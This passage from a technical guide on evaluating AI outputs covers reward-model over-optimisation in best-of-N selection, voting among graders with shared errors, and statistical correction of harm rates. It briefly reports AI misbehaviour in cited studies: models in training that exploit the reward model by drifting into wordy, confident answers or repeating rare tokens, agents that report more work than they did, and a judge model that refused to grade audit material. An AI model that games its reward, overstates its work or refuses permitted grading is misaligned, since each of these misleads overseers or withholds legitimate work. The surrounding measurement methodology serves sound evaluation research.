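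N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For the example at the start of this section, N* is e², or about 7. The true optimum was about 5, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score a public collection of mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They report summary statistics for three combinations of test set and generator, which gives 18 comparisons. Correct answers had a higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had a wider spread of scores in 16. They take this as evidence that over-optimisation is frequent.

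A wider spread makes a fall inevitable in theory, but not always in practice. Putting the averages into the formula gives an N* of about 22 for the reward model RAMO on school maths problems. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model on harder problems, the two spreads are nearly equal, and N* is too large for any team to reach. These figures are rough because the averages pool many problems and the scores often aren't normally distributed. For one Skywork model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones.

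The accuracy figures fit this more cautious reading. With the Skywork 8B model, picking the highest-scoring output solved 33.5% of problems at N = 32 and 39.5% at N = 8,192. But on the minority of problems where over-optimisation occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling early without labels. They fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores for one problem, assume that the higher curve belongs to the correct answers, and stop once they have passed the estimated N*. On the affected problems, this raised accuracy at N = 8,192 from 4.9% to 8.6%, so most of the loss remained. Over all problems, it saved 28% of the sampling cost and hardly changed accuracy, so it is more useful for saving money than for preventing the loss in accuracy.

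### Checking the top of the range before deployment

Gui and colleagues propose a check that uses labels. For each prompt, a team generates a pool of answers, ranks them by score, and compares the share of correct answers among the top few with the share in the whole pool. They call the difference the tail excess. If it is negative, the top-ranked answers are correct less often than answers picked at random from the pool. The check uses the scores only to rank answers, so rescaling them doesn't affect it.

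They applied it to public data with 32 answers per prompt, five tasks and 13 reward models, using the top four answers each time. The tail excess was negative in only six of the 65 combinations of task and model, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. On that set, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs with Starling-7B was 16.5 percentage points worse than picking one at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, results were best when choosing from two programs and 5.9 points worse when choosing from 32.

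Gui and colleagues tested whether the check was useful by measuring the tail excess on half of the prompts, limiting N where the excess was negative, and measuring the limit's effect on the other half. The limit gained an average of 9.2 points on the six bad combinations. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point because most needed no limit.

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the tail excess did, with an AUC of 0.972 compared with 0.983. Chance could explain the difference, and a limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-sized tests, too few to tell the two measures apart. The advantage of the tail excess is that it shows which values of N are at risk. The spread of the top scores, used without labels, had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing and a reason for caution about any stopping rule that uses only scores.

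Gui and colleagues found over-optimisation to be rare when they averaged over all the prompts in a task and stopped at 32 answers (N = 32). Yano and colleagues found it common, but they looked at single problems and went up to N = 8,192. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect at N = 32 but a dominant effect at N = 8,192. As with accept-or-reject grading, good results at one N don't rule out failure at a larger one.

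The reward model's input format can also cause the problem. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues used the Tulu 3 reward model to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both the question and the answer, performance did not clearly fall. When it was given only the answer, performance peaked at N = 4 and had dropped 6 points by N = 256. But the drop nearly disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat layout, so the unfamiliar layout seems to have caused much of it. Teams should run the check with exactly the format they will use later.

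### One selector, two results

The same scoring system can select answers well on one task and poorly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines several graders into one score, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer out of 4 to 64 was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when a single judge call accepted or rejected each answer.

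This is probably because precision among Weaver's top-scoring answers is high in mathematics and low in science, although Iyengar doesn't measure this directly.

Results are also harder to forecast when the highest-scoring output is picked, and the method that predicted accept-or-reject results well did worse here. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average, while simply extending the early success curve missed by 1.6. A small pilot contains few outputs with extremely high scores, and this kind of selection depends on those.

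### Why training is different

Picking the highest-scoring answer uses only the order of the scores, but training a language model against a reward model also depends on the distances between them. During training, the language model writes several answers, and the training method makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the two most common answers score 0.50 and 0.51, selection still picks the one that scored 0.51, but training barely changes the language model because the scores are so close.

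Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, because its top choice is the best output available. They also prove that training against such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model being trained usually writes. A much less accurate reward model can improve the model faster if it spreads those scores out.

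One experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated a public reward model's scores as the true quality of its answers. One of the reward models tested ranked answers in the true order but gave them scores that were closer together. Five others were trained in the normal way and ranked only 59–66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. All the reward models had a similar overall scale. Training with the perfect ranker improved true quality more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true scores.

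After one round of training, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while its accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and a broader accuracy measure correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, improvement levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and true quality can then start to fall.

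A reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading here too. One of the five reward models was trained only on such answers. It correctly ranked 76% of the answer pairs from other models, but only 59% of the pairs that Pythia wrote.

Training can also take the model further from its starting point, because it changes what the model produces, while best-of-N only chooses among outputs the model already produces. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one is little guide to a safe limit for the other. In lecture slides on learning from human feedback, Lambert says that the reward in such runs usually keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline, and the model drifts into wordy, confident answers or repeats rare tokens that the reward model scores highly. Checking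 the original model's top-scoring outputs can't show how the reward model will score outputs that appear only later in training.

### What helps

Using a smaller N is the simplest remedy, and it works when performance really does fall as N grows. In the example at the start, going from 1,000 answers to 5 would triple the success rate. But applying the same low limit to every task misses good answers. In the data from Yano and colleagues, stopping at 32 would have lowered the Skywork 8B model's overall result by 6 points. The limit should be based on labelled results for each task, as in the check by Gui and colleagues.

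Another remedy lowers the score of outputs that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen, and the method subtracts a penalty based on that error from the reward. This table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

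| Test set | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat 79.3%, the reward model's best result at any N. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar answer beat every method that used the reward model, which suggests that its top scores there were misleading. The network had trained only on GSM8K questions, so the penalty carried over to other subjects to some extent. A more exact network gave slightly worse results because it had learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers too.

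Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the rejected answer was wrong and also lacked the required final line, while the preferred one was correct and followed the format. They tested one small generator and mainly one reward model, only on reasoning tasks. In a safety evaluation that searches for rare harmful answers, the penalty on unfamiliar outputs could hide real harmful answers along with the false alarms, because the real ones are unusual too.

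The most direct way to address the problem is to collect new human labels for the highest-scoring outputs. A random sample contains too few of them, since only about 8 of 800 random outputs fall in the top 1% of scores. A team that plans to generate 1,000 outputs per prompt could instead take 200 prompts and label the highest-scoring output among N for each prompt, with N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This needs at most 800 labels and estimates the success rate at each N to within about 7 percentage points. If the rate drops clearly between 100 and 1,000, the team should generate only 100 outputs per prompt. The labellers need enough time and expertise, because the wrong outputs selected this way are the ones that look most convincing.

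The team can also retrain the reward model on such labels. Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, each with new feedback, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score, where β is the loss term in their separate curve for reinforcement learning. They assumed, without testing it, that every round behaves like the first. In this calculation, the extra rounds do not change the loss from ordinary noise. The retrained reward model will also give its highest scores to different outputs, so the team will need to label those as well.

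## Using several graders or asking one repeatedly

Human labels are expensive, so many teams first try to get more out of the graders they have by asking one grader several times or having several graders vote. Voting cancels errors that occur independently across calls, but if most of the calls share an error, voting preserves it and makes it look more certain.

### Independent and shared errors

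Suppose three graders each have a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 90%. If their errors are independent, a majority rule flags a harmless output only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Under a unanimity rule, a harmless output is flagged only if all three graders are wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time. The majority rule raises sensitivity to 97.2%, while unanimity lowers it to 72.9% because a single miss lets a harmful output through.

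If the errors are fully shared, the three graders always vote the same way, and both rules give the same results as one grader while requiring three times as many grader calls. The table also includes an intermediate case, where all three graders wrongly flag the same 5% of harmless outputs and miss the same 5% of harmful ones, and their remaining errors are independent. Precision is calculated assuming that 1% of outputs are harmful.

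| | One grader | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: false positive rate | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Independent errors: sensitivity | 90% | 97% | 73% |
| Independent errors: precision | 8% | 26% | 88% |
| Partly shared errors: false positive rate | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Partly shared errors: sensitivity | 90% | 94% | 81% |
| Partly shared errors: precision | 8% | 14% | 14% |
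| Fully shared errors: false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fully shared errors: sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fully shared errors: precision | 8% | 8% | 8% |

When about half of the errors are shared, requiring unanimity loses most of its advantage. Adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't restore it, because they would also misclassify the 5% of harmless outputs that the first three all misclassify.

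A team can also flag an output when any one of the graders does. If the graders' errors are independent, this rule catches 99.9% of harmful outputs but also flags 27% of harmless ones, so it is suitable only as a first screen before people review the flagged outputs.

### What repeating one judge can fix

Asking the same judge repeatedly removes only the variation between its runs. With enough runs, the majority settles on the verdict the judge gives most often, whether or not that verdict is right.

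In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation by having two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The test was deliberately hard because the two answers in each pair were similar in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias probably caused some of the changes in verdict.

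Newer judges can be much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether AI agents report more work than they did, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade 774 agent runs eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Using the majority of eight would therefore change about 2.3% of single verdicts and could improve accuracy by at most that much.

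Asking a grader repeatedly also doesn't remove position bias if the answers stay in the same order. Norman and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which was also one of Yagubyan's two judges. On MT-Bench, it matched its own majority verdict 97.5% of the time, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of the pairs. A team that can afford a second call would do better to swap the order than to repeat the same prompt.

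Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, give a way to predict what repeated votes will achieve. They measure the correlation ρ between the errors of repeated votes, which is 0 when the votes are independent and 1 when every vote repeats the first. Each item has its own probability that a vote on it will be right. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's accuracy p, with parameters

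α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

If a judge is right 90% of the time, the majority of three votes would be right 97.2% of the time when the correlation ρ is 0, 92.7% when it is 0.3 and 90.4% when it is 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the measured correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula's predictions were always within 2 percentage points of the jury's real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

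### When a majority vote lowers precision

A majority vote can also make a grader's acceptances less trustworthy. Iyengar analyses this for graders that accept or reject answers. If the probability that a single call accepts an answer is above one half, a majority vote over many calls will almost always accept it, and if the probability is below one half, the vote will almost never accept it. So a wrong answer that 75% of calls accept will pass nearly every vote over many calls.

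Precision falls when the vote multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. For a majority of k calls, the condition is

wrong answers accepted by k calls / wrong answers accepted by one call > correct answers accepted by k calls / correct answers accepted by one call.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% are each accepted by 75% of calls and the rest by 5%, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting adds no true acceptances, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. But if each correct answer is accepted by 60% of calls, the vote accepts them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53% because true acceptances grow proportionally more than false ones.

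Iyengar tested the condition on public data in which eight language-model judges had graded answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority of nine calls decided whether an answer was accepted. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of correct answers by 7%.

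| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision ceiling, one call | about 0.72 | 0.569 |
| Average precision ceiling, nine calls | about 0.72 | 0.638 |
| Change in success rate, 4 answers per question | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in success rate, 64 answers per question | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

The ceiling is the highest success rate that generating more answers per question could achieve. Using nine calls lowered it on 61% of the MATH-500 problems but hardly changed the average, so the extra calls on that benchmark neither helped nor hurt overall.

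Even on GPQA, more votes weren't always the best use of a fixed budget. Iyengar also fixed a total budget and counted each judge call the same as generating one answer. Always using nine calls then did 3.8 points worse than the best allocation, and always using one did 2.6 points worse. The best allocation depended on the budget, and the results come from one older generator.

### Panels of different models

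Different models might seem more likely to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. Kohli calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

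effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Five judges already give about 2.0, and adding more similar judges can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The partly shared errors in the first table correspond to a φ of 0.47, only slightly higher than the real panel's average.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On three other test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using an established statistical method for combining unreliable labellers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

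Choosing judges from different developers hardly reduced the correlation between them. It averaged 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking for written reasoning increased the correlation.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to panels, because a team needs labels to identify the best judge. Kohli notes earlier work in which panels did better than the *average* judge, so a team without labels may still use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge.

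Members of a safety panel may also disagree about what counts as harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) labelled responses by the majority vote of seven safety graders, whose agreement was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. StrongREJECT, which looks for compliance, and Llama Guard, which uses a list of hazards, disagreed systematically. A low error correlation between such graders doesn't mean their votes will converge on the truth. Replacing one compliance grader with a second hazard classifier could change the majority label on the same response.

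The measured effect of a defence can depend on which judges grade the outputs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch meant to make fine-tuned models safer. The paper's three judges all gave the same label on only 22.4% of about 276,000 graded outputs, less often than three coin tosses would match (25%). For some of the smaller models, using one judge instead of the majority turned a measured improvement in safety into a deterioration, or the reverse. A majority vote gives a single answer in such cases but doesn't establish which judge was right. A vote would likewise have overruled Claude Haiku's strict grading of financial advice in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

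Teams also use panels for practical reasons. In *Audit tools of the trade*, a study of automated audits of coding agents, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. It often refused to grade the material, so they switched to averaging the scores of three open models from different families. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 for the behaviours studied, though shared mistakes would also raise alpha.

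A panel's agreement with people is more informative, but it doesn't show that voting helped. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle sound and images, the majority vote of five judges matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. One of the five might have done as well alone, so the panel's score needs to be compared with the best single judge's.

### Requiring every run to agree

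Requiring every grader to agree before a response is flagged is attractive when false alarms overwhelm the people who read them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. The company's graders send flagged responses to analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. The company had a second model re-examine 140,000 flags from six months of grading, and that model failed to confirm 94% of them.

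The team then made three changes to 21 graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as harmful content or a factual error. Most graders now flag a response only if two to five runs of the same judge all return "fail". Grading stops at the first "pass", so most responses still need only about one call. The team also chose a judge model separately for each grader and softened the rubrics so that only clear, material failures count.

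On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the 21 graders together raised 4,002 flags before the changes and 88 afterwards. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

Unanimity probably explains only a small part of this. When the team kept the rubric fixed for three graders and went from one run to three, flags fell by about 40% on average. Five graders ended up with a single run and no vote. One of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their records that the rubric changes were the main cause.

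Requiring more runs to agree can only remove flags, so it can't explain the rise from 24 correct flags to 43. The new models and rubrics may have found more failures, but the checking also changed. People read all 88 of the later flags, while the team assessed the 4,002 earlier ones with fixed rules and human review. Some of the earlier flags that the rules dismissed may have been correct.

The evidence on missed failures is weaker. The team wrote or generated 570 severe failures, and people reviewed every one. After the changes, each grader caught all the cases meant for it. But the team had dropped borderline cases and any on which the human reviewers and language-model judges disagreed, which removed many of the cases a judge would be most likely to miss. It also used this set to choose the final settings. The smallest group had only 12 cases, so a grader that catches about 74% of such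 failures could still have caught all 12. Nobody labelled all of the ordinary test cases, so we don't know how many failures the graders passed.

Requiring a unanimous verdict risks missing less obvious failures. If a judge recognises a failure on 80% of runs, five runs will all flag it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so 67% of such failures never reach the main queue. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for an offline review queue but write that the rule wouldn't be appropriate for front-line moderation. They record split verdicts at lower priority, so a team can check them for missed failures.

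### When unanimous graders can be trusted

Shang and colleagues found that verdicts were more accurate when the judges were unanimous. The most common verdict among their five judges matched the human label on 76.5% of all 226 items, but on 97.7% of the items where all five agreed. Kohli found a smaller difference in the same direction, with nine judges right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. Still, these nine were wrong on 9.1% of the items they agreed on, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

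*A Coin Flip for Safety* found no reliable link between agreement and accuracy. On several harmful requests, the graders were nearly unanimous yet consistently disagreed with the human labels. The paper also tested each grader on the outputs that all the others had misjudged. Three graders with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these outputs. If the graders' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

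The two kinds of result are compatible if unanimity mainly identifies outputs that *look* clear-cut. In an ordinary mix of outputs, most that look clear-cut are easy, and the graders get them right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, another grader had already flagged every output. That grader was wrong about the harmless ones, many of which were explicit refusals, so other graders were more likely to be wrong about them too. Graders could also agree with each other and still be marked wrong if they used a different definition of harm from the labellers.

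Unanimity is therefore most useful for deciding which ordinary outputs people should read first. A team can have people review the split verdicts and only a small random sample of the unanimous ones. If an attack or a reward model selected the outputs for their high scores, or if the graders' definition of harm differs from the rubric's, the unanimous verdicts need as much checking as the split ones.

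### Measuring shared error before paying for a panel

A team can estimate how much repeated grading could improve accuracy without any labels. It can grade about 200 outputs five times each with the same judge and count how often a single verdict differs from the majority. If 2% of verdicts differ, a majority vote of five can improve accuracy by at most about 2 points.

To measure errors shared between different graders, the team needs a calibration set that every candidate grades. It should look at harmless and harmful outputs separately, because graders may share false alarms but not misses. Suppose two graders each flag 60 of 600 harmless outputs. Independent errors would overlap on about 6 outputs. If the overlap is 36, then

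φ = (0.06 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.56,

and a panel of three such graders has about 1.4 effective votes.

Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, but each of those judges was wrong on roughly 30% of the items, or about 60. A grader with a false positive rate of 10% would have to grade about 600 harmless outputs to make as many errors. With 50 labels, the overlap between two such graders' errors would be estimated from a handful of outputs.

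The team should then treat the panel as a single grader, count its false positives and false negatives, and compare them with those of the best individual grader. The team should choose the voting rule using one half of the labels and test it on the other. Keeping the results separate for each request or question also helps. Iyengar found that predictions based on average error rates overstated the benefit of nine calls on GPQA about twofold, because the judges were more lenient on some questions than on others.

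If the panel barely outperforms its best grader, the team can drop the others and spend the money on human labels for the flagged outputs.

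## Correcting reported rates for grader error

A team can also use human labels to correct the published rate. If it knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the share of outputs that are really harmful from the share flagged. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which raise the same problem. The correction removes the average effect of the grader's mistakes, but it adds uncertainty and can make a comparison between two models worse.

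### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a grader flags gives

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the grader would raise if nothing were harmful. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, reverses the shrinkage that the grader's errors cause.

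The classifier that Lin and colleagues checked had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If it flags 20% of a collection, the corrected rate is

(0.200 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.063 / 0.847 = 7.4%,

so nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

If the classifier flags only 10% of outputs, the formula gives an impossible rate of −4.4%. With a false positive rate of 13.7%, the classifier should flag more than 10% even if none of the outputs are harmful. The cause is either chance variation in the labels or outputs, or a lower false positive rate on these outputs than on the labelled ones. Reporting the result as 0% would hide this discrepancy.

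This grader can't measure rare harm. It should flag 13.7% of a collection with no harmful outputs and 14.5% of one where 1% are harmful. That difference of less than a point is too small to detect, because the grader's false positive rate, estimated from the 314 harmless responses that people labelled, could be anywhere from about 10% to 18%.

The raw rate isn't always too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it is too high below a certain true rate and too low above it:

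crossing point = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

For the classifier above, the crossing point is 89%, so nearly every realistic raw rate is an overestimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's crossing point is 20%, so the correction barely changes the raw rate for pairs of AI reviewers, which was about 20%. Pairs that included a human had raw rates of 5% to 8%, which the correction lowers to about 2% and 6%.

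*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula also requires a grader that does better than guessing. The formula divides by J, so it is undefined when J is 0 and turns small errors into large ones when J is close to 0.

A team that only needs to know whether a model stays below a limit can convert the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with

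converted limit = false positive rate + J × original limit.

If the limit is 5% harmful outputs, the grader in the running example should flag fewer than 17.9% of outputs. The team still has to account for uncertainty in the grader's error rates before declaring that the model passed.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The usual interval for a raw rate of 20% on 2,000 outputs runs from 18.2% to 21.8%. It covers only the luck of which outputs the team happened to grade, and it doesn't come close to including the corrected rate of 7.4%. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in the grader's error rates:

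variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J².

Here p is the raw rate on n graded outputs, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of outputs that people labelled harmless and harmful, respectively. The 95% interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For 2,000 graded outputs and the 500 labelled ones, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000080, 0.000322 and 0.0000005. Dividing their sum by J² (0.717) gives a variance of 0.00056 and an interval of ±4.6 percentage points, from 2.8% to 12.1%. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity and almost none from uncertainty about sensitivity. Grading more outputs would therefore help very little, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ±4.2 points.

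Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted version of the interval for small samples. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group, makes a similar adjustment to the raw rate, and moves the centre of the interval a little. In this example, the adjusted interval is 2.3% to 11.7%. In their simulations, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 labels, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the grader's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

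A team that has no labels yet may not need the grader. If people labelled a random 500 of the 2,000 outputs and the team ignored the grader, the interval around a true rate of 7.4% would be ±2.3 points, half as wide as the corrected rate's interval. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone, assuming unlimited free grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be more precise. At 90%, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, for rates between 6% and 94%.

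Real judges often fall short of this. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough at any true rate, but GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

Correction works worst when harm is rare. To measure a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point with the running example's grader, a team would need about 25,000 labelled harmless outputs to estimate the grader's specificity precisely enough. The team could get the same precision without the grader by labelling about 1,500 randomly chosen outputs.

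### Dividing the labels between harmful and harmless outputs

When harm is uncommon, most outputs are harmless, so an error in the estimated specificity affects nearly all of them. The team should then spend most of its labels on harmless outputs. For a fairly accurate grader, Lee and colleagues give this approximate rule:

harmless labels / harmful labels = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)).

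With a raw rate of 20%, the first factor is 4 and the second is about 2.9, so the team should label nearly 12 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

| Division of 500 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 250 harmless, 250 harmful | ±5.1 points |
| 314 harmless, 186 harmful (the actual sample) | ±4.6 points |
| 460 harmless, 40 harmful (the rule) | ±4.0 points |

Applying the rule requires rough error rates before labelling starts, and Lee and colleagues suggest getting them from a pilot with about ten outputs of each kind. Such a small pilot gives poor estimates, but errors in them don't change the result much. A division of 425 to 75 would still give ±4.1 points.

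Nobody knows which outputs are harmful until people have labelled them. A random sample from a collection with little harm will contain plenty of harmless outputs but few harmful ones. The team can add harmful outputs from attacks that are known to work, if the grader handles them in the same way as the harmful outputs in the collection. If the team uses the grader's verdicts to find harmful outputs, it has to reweight the labels to correct for that selection.

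### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. The team labels a random sample of the outputs it is evaluating and has the grader mark everything. Suppose people call 7% of the labelled sample harmful and the grader flags 19% of it. The grader's rate is 12 points too high there. If it flags 20% of the remaining outputs, subtracting 12 points gives an estimate of 8%. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it needs neither sensitivity nor specificity:

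estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled outputs − grader's rate on labelled outputs).

The simple version sets λ to 1. With λ at 0, the grader has no influence and the estimate is just the human rate. A tuned version called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best value is

λ = share of outputs left unlabelled × (share of flagged outputs that are harmful − share of passed outputs that are harmful).

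If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to harm, the two shares are equal, λ is 0, and the team keeps its human estimate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by zero in this case.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods mathematically. They prove that in large samples, simple PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect grader that beats guessing, and that the tuned version is the most precise of all. The proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Their formulas give these intervals for the running example's grader, with a true rate of 7.4%, 500 random labels and 2,000 other graded outputs:

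| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.0 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | ±3.4 points |
| 500 human labels alone | ±2.3 points |
| Tuned PPI (λ = 0.29) | ±2.0 points |

Rogan–Gladen and simple PPI both do worse here than using the human labels alone, because they give too much weight to the grader's many false alarms. The tuned method does better than the human labels alone, but only by as much as adding about 160 more labels would.

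That saving is limited, however many outputs the grader marks. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, each randomly chosen label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the grader. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces a software library for these methods, gives a safety example. A judge marked 568 conversations between users and AI assistants and found about 65.5% risky, about 13 percentage points more than the experts did. Its correlation with the experts was about 0.59, so 100 labels could be worth about 153. The library can also use the judge's uncertainty to choose which conversations to label, which may save more.

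The potential savings in human labels from these corrections tend to be smallest for the newest models, where evaluators most need help. A judge of those models is often only as accurate as the model it evaluates. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, in this case, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

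Weak judges may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human votes for each pair of models and two GPT judges for the rest. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, compared with 27 to 30 for tuned PPI. But the standard formula would give an interval at most 26 points wide from the same number of human votes alone, so the judges don't seem to have saved any labels.

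### When the labelled outputs differ from the rest

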